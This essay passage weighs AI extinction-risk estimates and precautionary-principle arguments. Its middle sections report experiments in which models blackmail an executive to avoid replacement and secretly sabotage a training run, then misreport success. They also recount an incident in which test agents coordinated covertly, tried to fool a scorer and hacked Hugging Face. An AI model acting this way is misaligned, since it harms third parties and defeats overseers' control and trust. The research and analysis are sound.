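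The wording of a question also affects the answers. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than the general outcome. Yet the researchers who were asked about control gave the higher median. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its 2023 survey describes a study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues gave some people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts points out that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that researchers who answered 10% or 50% are unlikely to have meant a tiny fraction of a percent.

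A difference of a few percentage points in the estimated risk can change which policy is better. Under the assumptions of the previous section, a one-year worldwide pause would save more lives than it lost if the risk was above about 7%. The medians of 5% and 10% from the 2023 survey fall on either side of that threshold.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) think that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. In the summer of 2024 they asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. This result does not contradict the medians, because a person can put extinction at 5% and still worry most about something that is already happening. AI Impacts notes that only 4% of the people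 O'Donovan and colleagues contacted ended up in the results, compared with 15% for its own survey.

### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. They published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024 and reissued it in October 2026, adding that the newer estimates are no more rigorous. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI existential risk.

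Forecasters can estimate a risk from similar past cases. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they choose. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as the past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

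A forecaster can also calculate the risk from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they understand the laws of motion well and have records of past impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI developers, governments and future AI systems will behave.

That leaves personal judgement. Some people have excellent records at forecasting elections and wars, but those records are little evidence of skill with very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 50 unrelated disasters whose true chance is 1 in 10,000. Almost certainly none will happen. But even if 1% were correct, there would be a 60% chance that none happened, so the absence of disasters would be only weak evidence that the forecaster was wrong.

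Narayanan and Kapoor also have a political objection. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that does not rely on controversial beliefs reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open releases of AI models, which would impose sacrifices on companies and users because of a speculative risk. They do not object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the panel that produced the 2026 expert figures above, and both accept that private organisations may find forecasts of AI risk useful.

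AI Impacts replies that governments cannot avoid guessing. A government that rushes a technology has made a bet about its dangers, just as one that regulates it has, and the rough estimates of thousands of researchers may be better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. The survey also disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. AI Impacts found the same 5% median among researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed worriers did not produce the figure, but many of the answers came from people with little more than a first impression.

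Commenting on the 2024 AI Snake Oil essay, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it. He was happy to support policies that make sense across a range of estimates, but did not think that ignorance favoured leaving AI unrestricted.

Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare events are useful to policymakers. Forecasters can make such probabilities more accountable by starting with disasters small enough to observe. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project that uses AI forecasters to predict AI disasters ranging from those that kill a thousand people to those that kill a tenth of the world's population. The forecasters put the chance of the largest at under 0.5% by 2030 and under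 5% by 2050. The forecasts of smaller disasters will build up a track record, which should help in judging the forecasts of large ones if both kinds arise in the same way, but will help much less if a catastrophe comes without smaller disasters first.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly that a risk estimate such as 10% cannot justify an expensive law on its own, but they have not shown that the risk is small. A policymaker who agrees with them still has to decide which precautions, if any, to take, and needs a rule that works without a trusted probability.

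### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt at such a rule. It is a family of rules for acting against serious harm before the harm is scientifically certain, and some are much more demanding than others.

Governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. They agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, nobody should put off cost-effective measures merely because scientists are not yet certain. The declaration doesn't require any particular measure, and people can still argue about which measures are cost-effective. The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* applies similar reasoning to AI. It concludes that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive warrants research and precautionary measures, though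 it leaves open which ones.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They derive this duty by combining the right to life with the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute exactly what the principle requires. Even if courts accepted the duty, governments would have to decide how much regulation would satisfy it.

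Strong forms of the precautionary principle reverse the burden of proof. In the World Charter for Nature of 1982, the United Nations declared that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 placed the burden on whoever proposes an activity. They also dropped the Rio Declaration's restriction to serious or irreversible damage and called for precaution against any threat to health or the environment.

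The legal scholar Cass Sunstein does not object to the weak form, but in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) he argues that the strong forms forbid every option, including doing nothing. One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. Under the existing limit, arsenic might in the worst case have killed over 100 people a year, so the strong principle required a stricter one. The stricter limit would have cost over $200 million a year. Some economists estimate that regulation causes one death for every $7 million it costs, because poorer people are less healthy. On that estimate, the stricter limit might have killed about 30 people a year, so the principle forbade it too.

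The same thing happens with AI. Releasing a powerful system might lead to disaster, so the strong principle forbids it. Banning the system might deprive patients of a cure or leave the technology to a less careful government, so the principle forbids the ban too. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they consider one danger at a time, notice the new and vivid ones, and mind a loss more than missing an equal gain. A ban may therefore seem obviously cautious to someone who has been reading about rogue AI but not to someone waiting for a cancer drug.

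### Gardiner's conditions

Philosophers have tried to repair the principle by limiting when it applies. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) starts from a rule called maximin, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a rule for everyday life it would be absurd, since the worst outcome of crossing a road is death. But Gardiner thinks it is reasonable under certain conditions, most of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

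- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes.
- They care little about anything they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic threats. This is Gardiner's own addition, and it excludes dangers that somebody has merely imagined.

Sunstein's arsenic example fails these conditions, because regulators had at least rough figures for the deaths and costs. AI fits them better, because the surveys give good reason to say that nobody has a reliable probability, and hardly anybody would accept extinction as a possible outcome. People disagree more about whether the threat is realistic, which depends on evidence that surveys cannot provide.

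The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Bostrom's calculations assumed that superintelligence might give people many centuries of healthy life, and anyone who expects that will care a great deal about getting it. A permanent ban therefore fits Gardiner's conditions poorly, at least for people who share Bostrom's hopes. A temporary restriction fits better because it mostly postpones the gains, but people who are old or seriously ill could still lose everything they hoped to get from the technology.

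This repair also has a drawback. Once the worst outcome counts as realistic, maximin gives no weight to how likely it is. It then treats a threat with a true chance of 1 in a million the same as one with a chance of 1 in 3, so most of the disagreement becomes about which outcomes count as realistic.

### Steel's proportionality

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, takes a different approach in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He says anyone who uses the principle must first specify how serious the harm must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what precaution follows. The precaution must then be proportional to the threat, which Steel says involves two requirements.

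Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also forbid it. This requirement answers Sunstein directly. Suppose a government adopts a rule to restrict any activity for which scientists can describe a plausible route to global catastrophe. Under this rule, it must cut greenhouse gas emissions. A carbon tax would make some people poorer, but there is no comparably plausible route from the tax to global catastrophe, so the rule does not forbid it. The paralysis Sunstein describes arises when people demand very little evidence and count even small harms.

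Efficiency then requires choosing the least burdensome precaution that passes the consistency test. If outside safety tests would protect people as well as a ban, the government should require the tests.

The consistency requirement obliges both sides of the AI debate to use one standard of evidence. Someone who wants a ban because researchers can describe how a misaligned system might take over must also consider equally plausible ways the ban could lead to catastrophe. Bostrom, for example, warns that a pause could drive the work into military programmes. If a secret programme would probably be more dangerous than an open one, the ban fails the standard used to justify it. Supporters can answer that good enforcement would prevent this, but their evidence for that must be at least as good as their evidence for the original danger. Likewise, an opponent who rejects takeover scenarios as speculative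 can't rely on speculation about how a ban might go wrong.

### Fifty small risks

People using the repaired principle must still decide whether to apply it to one decision at a time or to a series of decisions. The philosopher Johanna Thoma raises this problem in *Time for Caution* (2022), and Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses it to explain why the precautionary principle might never require a ban on dangerous AI.

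Suppose companies will release 50 new models over the coming years, and each release has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe if none has happened before it. The chance that all 50 turn out safely is 0.998 multiplied by itself 50 times:

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.905 = 0.095

The series as a whole therefore carries a risk of about 9.5%. A regulator who applies the principle only to risks above 1%, and who examines the models one by one, will approve every release even though the combined risk is more than nine times the threshold.

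Keeping a running total is of limited help. The total passes 1% at the sixth release, but the company behind that release can fairly object that its model is no more dangerous than the five already on the market. In practice, the threshold would also be vague, such as "a suitable likelihood", so nobody could tell which release had crossed it.

The regulator also cannot look for a policy that comes out best on both views. A release judged alone brings real benefits at very little risk, and Vredenburgh thinks the principle is then likely to require it, but the same release calls for caution when judged as part of the series. The principle does not settle which view to take. Vredenburgh expects politicians to take the short view, as they have with climate change.

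The rule that weighs risk reduction against cost avoids this problem because it has no threshold. If the loss of everyone alive is valued at $80 quadrillion, a 0.2% risk is an expected loss of $160 trillion, and each release would need benefits of at least that size. But a regulator can use this rule only if it trusts the 0.2% estimate. A fixed risk budget for the whole series also requires trustworthy estimates. A 1% total would allow each of the 50 models a risk of about 0.02%, which is too small for any test to measure.

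Some dangers also grow without any single model causing them. Vredenburgh uses the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk, in which AI gradually weakens connected institutions until some shock brings them down. The 2008 financial crisis developed in roughly this way. Banks ran down their reserves for years without visible harm, because any bank short of cash could borrow from another. Central banks now run stress tests on the banking system, and Vredenburgh suggests developing similar tests for societies that depend on AI.

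Some philosophers put more hope in a serious accident that would persuade the public to support a ban. Vredenburgh doubts that anyone could use this as a strategy. The accident would have to be bad enough to change minds without destroying humanity. A regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of such an accident would also be using its victims as a means of protecting everyone else.

### Applying the principle to three proposals

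The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, comes closest to a strong form of the precautionary principle, because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on development that would end only once there was both broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, so even a perfect safety proof would not be enough without public support.

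That standard is very demanding. The researchers in the December 2024 survey were far from a consensus, so the prohibition could last for decades. The longer it lasts, the harder it is to satisfy Gardiner's condition about gains, although people could still use less capable AI for medicine. Steel's consistency requirement makes enforcement crucial, because a prohibition that only careful developers obeyed might increase the danger. The statement covers the whole series of releases at once because it prohibits the end point. But a company could approach superintelligence in small steps, and it would need a clear definition to know which step was prohibited.

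Amodei instead puts most of the burden of proof on people who want much stricter rules. He favours "limited rules while we learn" whether there is evidence for stronger ones, and wants these limited rules to be simple and no more burdensome than necessary. Companies could keep developing AI under them. Much stricter rules would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than exists today, with enough detail to write rules that might work. He thinks there is a decent chance that such evidence will appear. His test mainly covers when to tighten the rules, and he gives no corresponding test for removing them.

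This is close to the Rio Declaration, and it easily meets Steel's efficiency requirement. Amodei's reasons resemble those of Narayanan and Kapoor, whose political objection applies less to light rules. He points out that regulation can destroy economic value, can coerce people who doubt the risk and may be right, and often backfires. But if regulators wait for evidence, it may come too late, which Narayanan and Kapoor concede is possible with an existential risk. Vredenburgh's argument adds to this concern, because 50 releases could each seem acceptable and none might produce the concrete evidence that Amodei wants. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, so he has a financial interest in where the burden lies, though he supports rules that would bind his company.

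On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a middle course. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI companies to agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could continue up to each limit but would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going beyond it. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

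Such limits would handle the 50 releases better than a review of each model. A company could not pass a limit by taking many small steps, because the limit applies to the total ability its models have reached, and nobody would have to estimate a 0.2% risk. The gains from AI would mostly be delayed rather than lost, which fits Gardiner's conditions. The proposal also seems more likely than a complete prohibition to satisfy Steel's efficiency requirement, provided that safeguards can be tested at each stage. But an agreement among companies does not bind those that refuse to join, and how well the limits work depends heavily on who decides whether the safeguards are adequate.

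It also depends on measuring ability well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected that using it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. If he is right, a company could stay within the limit while its models became much more dangerous.

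## Judging the evidence that the risk is serious

Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle covers only realistic threats, and Steel's requires people to say how strong the evidence for a threat must be. Someone who makes the precaution claim about AI needs four things:

- a mechanism that could produce a catastrophe
- signs that the parts of this mechanism exist
- no good reason to rule the mechanism out
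- a precaution that would lower the risk

Precaution does not require a detailed account of how the catastrophe would unfold, or a probability above one half. A fire inspector who finds oily rags beside a boiler can order the owner to move them without knowing what would ignite them or thinking that a fire is likely.

### How low the bar should be

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible harm is, the less evidence people should need before taking it seriously. Hospitals and courts already adjust their standards of evidence to the harm a mistake would cause. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one could be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

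Price was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the harms AI already causes. Price takes no side on how large the danger is, but thinks those who want to set it aside bear the heavier burden of proof. Sceptics also have to allow for their own mistakes. If a sceptic argues that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is wrong is probably much larger.

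The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make a seal fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests holding AI to the much stricter standard of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Price treats this as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept for the whole species.

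If the lives of everyone alive are worth $80 quadrillion in total, removing a 1 in 10 million risk of everyone dying is worth $8 billion. That would pay for a lot of research and testing, but not for a worldwide halt. Price sets a low probability for taking a risk seriously, but a higher one is needed to justify an expensive precaution.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, demands more of AI companies. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which OpenAI did that month. Altman had no reliable estimate of the risk, was staking 8 billion lives instead of four, and had asked almost none of those people for permission. Häggström thinks this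 gives Altman an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver. But a new AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes, which counts in favor of releasing it.

Häggström gives expected deaths very serious weight, but because of the risk of a Pascal's mugging, he doubts that arithmetic alone can settle how much risk is acceptable. He therefore names no threshold and says developers should convincingly show that a system's risk is small before they release it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has named a threshold of 2%, but Häggström warns that the risks would accumulate if companies applied it to each release separately.

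Häggström also argues that no existing test could provide the proof he asks for. Testers cannot try every situation a model will encounter in use, and their results are worthless if the model can deceive them. If developers cannot meet the demand for proof, it amounts to a prohibition, and its supporters then have to count the benefits that would be lost.

### The parts of the mechanism

Häggström argues for the danger in three steps. First, people can build a machine far better than any human at the skills needed to take over the world. Second, they can do it in the not-too-distant future. Third, unless they make sure its aims serve people, it may develop other aims and put those ahead of human welfare. He thinks the first step is hard to deny, because evolution is unlikely to have reached the limit of intelligence and thinking does not seem to require a biological brain. He accepts that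 people can reasonably dispute the timing.

The last step rests partly on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any aim gives a capable system reason to protect itself and gather resources, because it will achieve little if somebody switches it off or it lacks the means to act. The precaution claim requires only signs that ordinary training could produce dangerous aims, while the default claim requires evidence that it probably will.

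Nobody can yet experiment on a superintelligence, so researchers test whether current models ever work against the people in charge of them, whether they do so to achieve a goal, and whether they hide it.

### Experiments that look for misbehaviour

In June 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on 16 models from several companies. Each model played an assistant that managed email for a fictional firm and was told to promote American interests. The emails revealed that the firm was abandoning that goal, that an executive planned to replace the assistant the same day, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. In control runs, with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, no model misbehaved.

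Anthropic's researchers designed the experiment to rule out honest alternatives to blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the board could not be reached, and that his likely successors agreed with him. The experiment shows that many models would choose blackmail over failure when they seemed to have no other choice, but not how often they would face such a choice. Anthropic knew of no similar case in real use.

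A year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage research they objected to. In the fictional scenario, an AI project team planned a training run that would weaken a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The project's records showed that the AI agent working on it had objected, and that the project leader had then restricted its right to post. In one trial, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the agent, replaced a crucial file with zeros so that the training would appear normal but leave that ability intact. It reported success and admitted the swap only when the leader asked direct questions.

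Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one run, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. All 12 models sometimes interfered openly, blocking or changing the work without permission but telling the team.

Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and had adjusted the scenario using a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against using the rates to rank models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It committed secret sabotage in 7 of those runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there were too few runs to tell whether the suspicion made a difference.

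Searching for failures can also mislead researchers about what causes them. Suppose researchers threaten to shut a model down, see no misbehaviour, and change the scenario until they see some. If they then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably become less common even if the threat had no effect, because they had picked a version in which the rate happened to be high.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so they too had to adjust the scenarios. But they tested each change on randomly chosen models and random combinations of conditions. They then collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 scenarios. Much of the misbehaviour was mild, such as an assistant leaving out a message that recommended discontinuing the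 assistant.

Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 conditions. Six should matter to a system that is strategically pursuing its own aims, such as whether it faces replacement or whether anyone will review its actions. The other six, such as the date and the amount of irrelevant text, have no strategic importance. The two groups explained the misbehaviour about equally well, and the strategic conditions did not become more important in more capable models.

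In 92% of the cases with a clear effect, misbehaviour rose when the researchers gave a model a goal or created a conflict between its goals and people's. But it made little difference whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything, which is some evidence that the models were not acting mainly to get results. The researchers caution that they made this condition less conspicuous than the threats and conflicts, and do not know whether the models understood it as intended.

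### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody was trying to make them misbehave. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and believed it had isolated them from the internet.

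Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be especially persistent.

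Some of the tasks were impossible by accident. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the flags. Hundreds of agents worked together on ways to fool it. Some volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information.

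On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials on the public internet and shared them. About 700 agents joined the attack, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. They gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events and credits AI-assisted monitoring with first detecting the attack. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own test until 20 July. Its staff had found agents using an earlier message board in June and had decided they did not need to stop the test.

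OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the solutions, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. On either account, they attacked a company to pass a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

The incident is evidence for instrumental convergence outside a simulation. Nobody told the agents to collect credentials, gain internet access or recruit each other, but all of these helped them cheat. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded similar behaviour. For example, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program instead broke into where it was stored, copied it and received a reward. Cheating and probing of this kind became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model.

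However, METR did not report any agent seeking power over people. Agents disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts, but every case METR found was a small trial, and the agents' reasoning about it always concerned the automated scorer, not human reviewers.

The conditions were also unusual. The test required hacking, many tasks had no solution, and OpenAI had removed protections that its customers' models have. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut attacks on infrastructure outside the task to less than 1% of the earlier rate. This suggests that the danger in ordinary use was much smaller. But companies often test their most capable models without such protections, so models do run in the kind of setting where these agents misbehaved.

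METR did not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training produced the behaviour. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the transcripts, and could not rule out that the model had misled it. OpenAI has disclosed separate incidents at two outside testers, in which its models reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests.

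### Reasons for doubt and useful precautions

Some people rule out an AI takeover because a system without a robot body can only produce text. Häggström replies that AI agents can already use the internet and could persuade people to do physical work for them. The July incident makes the claim about internet use hard to dispute.

A better reason for doubt is that people would notice a dangerous system and stop it. In the July incident, Hugging Face locked the agents out, OpenAI later shut down the research model, and investigators could read much of the agents' planning. A far more capable system might hide its plans or act too quickly for anyone to respond. Nobody has shown that it would, but the incident gives no assurance that it would not, especially as OpenAI took a week longer than Hugging Face to realise what was happening.

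There are also precautions that would probably have helped. OpenAI has an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI ran it on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It is unknown whether a reviewer could catch a system much more capable than itself. But if the lives of everyone alive are valued at $80 quadrillion, a $1 billion monitoring programme would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 80 million. A worldwide halt would have to lower the risk far more to be worth its cost, and neither the experiments nor the incident shows whether it would.

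### When ignorance passes for evidence

A low bar is easy to abuse, because almost any danger can meet it if the harm is large enough. Opponents can rarely prove that the chance of something new is below 1 in 10 million. A campaigner can therefore win attention for a danger and then demand a ban without further evidence that the danger is large or that the ban would help.

Results from contrived experiments are easy to misread. A headline about models that blackmail people 96% of the time sounds like a measurement of how models behave in actual use. Readers who aren't told the details of the scenario cannot know that its designers tried to leave the models no other way to achieve their goals.

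Another problem, raised by people who study existential risk, is that they seem more concerned about dangers that are harder to analyse. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord ranks AI as the greatest existential risk but calls the case for it the most speculative among the major risks in the book. Climate scientists can check their models against past changes in temperature, while people who study AI catastrophe have to rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments and present systems that may differ greatly from future ones.

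Suppose researchers start with 20 possible dangers and give each a 10% chance of being a real threat to humanity. They can analyse only ten of them thoroughly. On average, they will find that one of these is real and stop worrying about the other nine. The ten they cannot analyse stay at 10%. Their list now has 11 dangers. Ten are there only because nobody could analyse them, and on average nine of those ten are harmless.

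If ten possible dangers each have a 10% chance of being real, it is reasonable to take precautions against all of them, since on average one is real and nobody knows which. Someone can think closer study would probably show AI to be a minor danger and still worry about it more than about dangers that researchers have examined and mostly ruled out. But it would be a mistake to raise the estimate above 10% merely because years have passed without anyone disproving the danger. With so little evidence, the starting estimate also matters a great deal, and people who start at 50% and 1% can read the same studies and still disagree widely.

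### What would lower the estimate

One way to tell whether a risk estimate rests on evidence or ignorance is to ask what finding would lower it and whether anyone has looked for that finding. Manhattan Project physicists had a good answer when some uncertainty remained about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, because they could calculate whether the reaction would sustain itself. Three of them examined the problem and, as Häggström recounts, found ignition very unlikely, though their 1946 report, which came after the first bomb had gone off, still called further work "highly desirable".

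Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI, but researchers have looked for reassuring evidence and sometimes found it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether models misbehave more often when misbehaving would achieve something. Finding no effect would have counted against the idea that models act strategically. They found only a small effect, which should lower the estimate of the risk a little.

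Anthropic has also tried to train its models not to blackmail people. According to The Jerusalem Post, the company reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in these tests. This improvement may not extend much beyond blackmail. Lynch and colleagues found that newer Claude models still interfered with the research project without permission in as many as 13 of 20 runs, although they told the team. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that, among the models whose reasoning they could read, the recent Claude models were the most likely to write that they were in a test.

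Investigating the risk can also raise the estimate of it. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating was increasing, though the records could have shown that it was rare or declining. Some questions remain unexamined. An obvious next step after the July incident would be to test whether the research model would do more serious harm, but OpenAI has deactivated the model and restricted access to it, even for its own researchers.

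A belief fails this test if no result could count against it. Someone who treats bad behaviour as proof of misalignment, and good behaviour as proof that the model is hiding its aims, will never find a reason to worry less. Häggström comes close to this when he calls safety testing circular because testers must trust the model not to deceive them. His concern is legitimate, since models sometimes suspect a test. But researchers can look for evidence that a model behaves differently when it does. Anthropic asked Claude to decide whether its situation was real before acting, and found that it misbehaved more when it said the situation was real. If it had behaved the same either way, that would have been some reassurance.

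Sceptics should say what finding would raise their estimate of the risk. In 2025, a sceptic could reasonably discount the blackmail experiments because AI agents had done nothing of the kind outside a simulation. If the July 2026 attack on a real company has not changed that sceptic's estimate at all, the lack of real cases was probably not their reason for doubting the danger.

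## Judging the case that catastrophe is the default outcome

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can do harm nobody asked for. Someone can take that seriously and still expect people to keep control of AI, because there are several ways to avoid a catastrophe and only one of them has to work. AI might stop improving before it becomes dangerous enough to cause one. Governments might ban the most dangerous systems. Developers might train systems that never try to take over, or people might catch and disable the ones that do.

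A realistic chance that all of these fail is enough for the precaution claim, but the default claim requires reasons to think they probably will fail, at least if companies have built advanced AI without special countermeasures.

### From Bostrom to Yudkowsky and Soares

Bostrom devoted a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to whether doom is the default outcome. His answer combined three ideas. The first superintelligence might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. It could have almost any aim, even only calculating the digits of pi, because intelligence does not guarantee good values. Whatever its aim, instrumental convergence would give it reason to seek power. Bostrom concluded that catastrophe was a plausible default outcome, which is more cautious than calling it probable.

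Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which a system with bad aims cooperates while it is weak, because that serves its aims better, and rebels once it is strong enough. Good behaviour in early tests might therefore show only that the system is still too weak to rebel. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) traces the older argument about power to work by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012.

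Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book applies this reasoning to AI as companies now train it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, break the book's case into four claims that must all be true:

- Companies can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
- Systems trained in this way will not have aims compatible with human survival.
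- A misaligned superintelligence could overpower people.
- The first failure would be final, and people would get no useful warning of it.

The main evidence for the first claim is that AI has kept improving as companies used more computing power and data. Amodei writes that AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic three years earlier and has now begun to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. Barrett and colleagues accept that AI has improved this way so far but question whether the trend will continue all the way to superintelligence.

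The claim about aims is the most disputed. Engineers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, not by writing aims into it, and many different aims could produce the same scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who love ice cream and use contraception. They expect a trained AI to have a similarly messy mix of aims, "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". If even one of those aims had no limit, more matter and energy would always help a little, so the AI would take resources that people need to live, even if it didn't hate anyone.

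Experiments with the video game CoinRun give this some support. Researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned a different aim from the intended one, and nothing in its training had revealed the difference. But this was a small system playing one game, and researchers dispute how much the result shows about language models.

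Amodei largely accepts the third claim. He thinks a data centre full of AI geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. The fourth claim rests on what Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between before and after. While AI is too weak to kill everyone, engineers can make mistakes and correct them. Once it is strong enough, methods they could test only on weak systems have to work the first time.

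The book's title is conditional on somebody building superintelligence, so it depends only on the last three claims. Someone who is 80% sure of each, assuming the ones before it, should put the chance of catastrophe at 51%, barely enough to support the default claim. At 75% each, the chance falls to 42%. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. To put the chance at 95%, they would have to be about 98% sure of each of the three claims. An objection can therefore undermine their near certainty without refuting the default claim.

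### Counting possible aims

One argument for the second claim is that most of the aims training could produce are bad. Yudkowsky and Soares write that many aims could lead an AI to act friendly, and that most of them "don't produce good (or even survivable) results" when an AI pursues them hard. For example, a system might act friendly because it aims at people's wellbeing, at high ratings, or at keeping friendly conversations going. A superintelligence with the last aim might replace people with machines that chat using fewer resources. If bad aims vastly outnumber good ones, training seems almost certain to produce a bad one.

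That follows only if training picks among the possible aims roughly at random. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replies that most possible motives for bringing cookies to the office are not generous either, yet nobody assumes that a colleague who brings them is a poisoner. *counting arguments and ai*, by the blogger segyges, objects that the same reasoning would seem to rule out autocorrect, which works.

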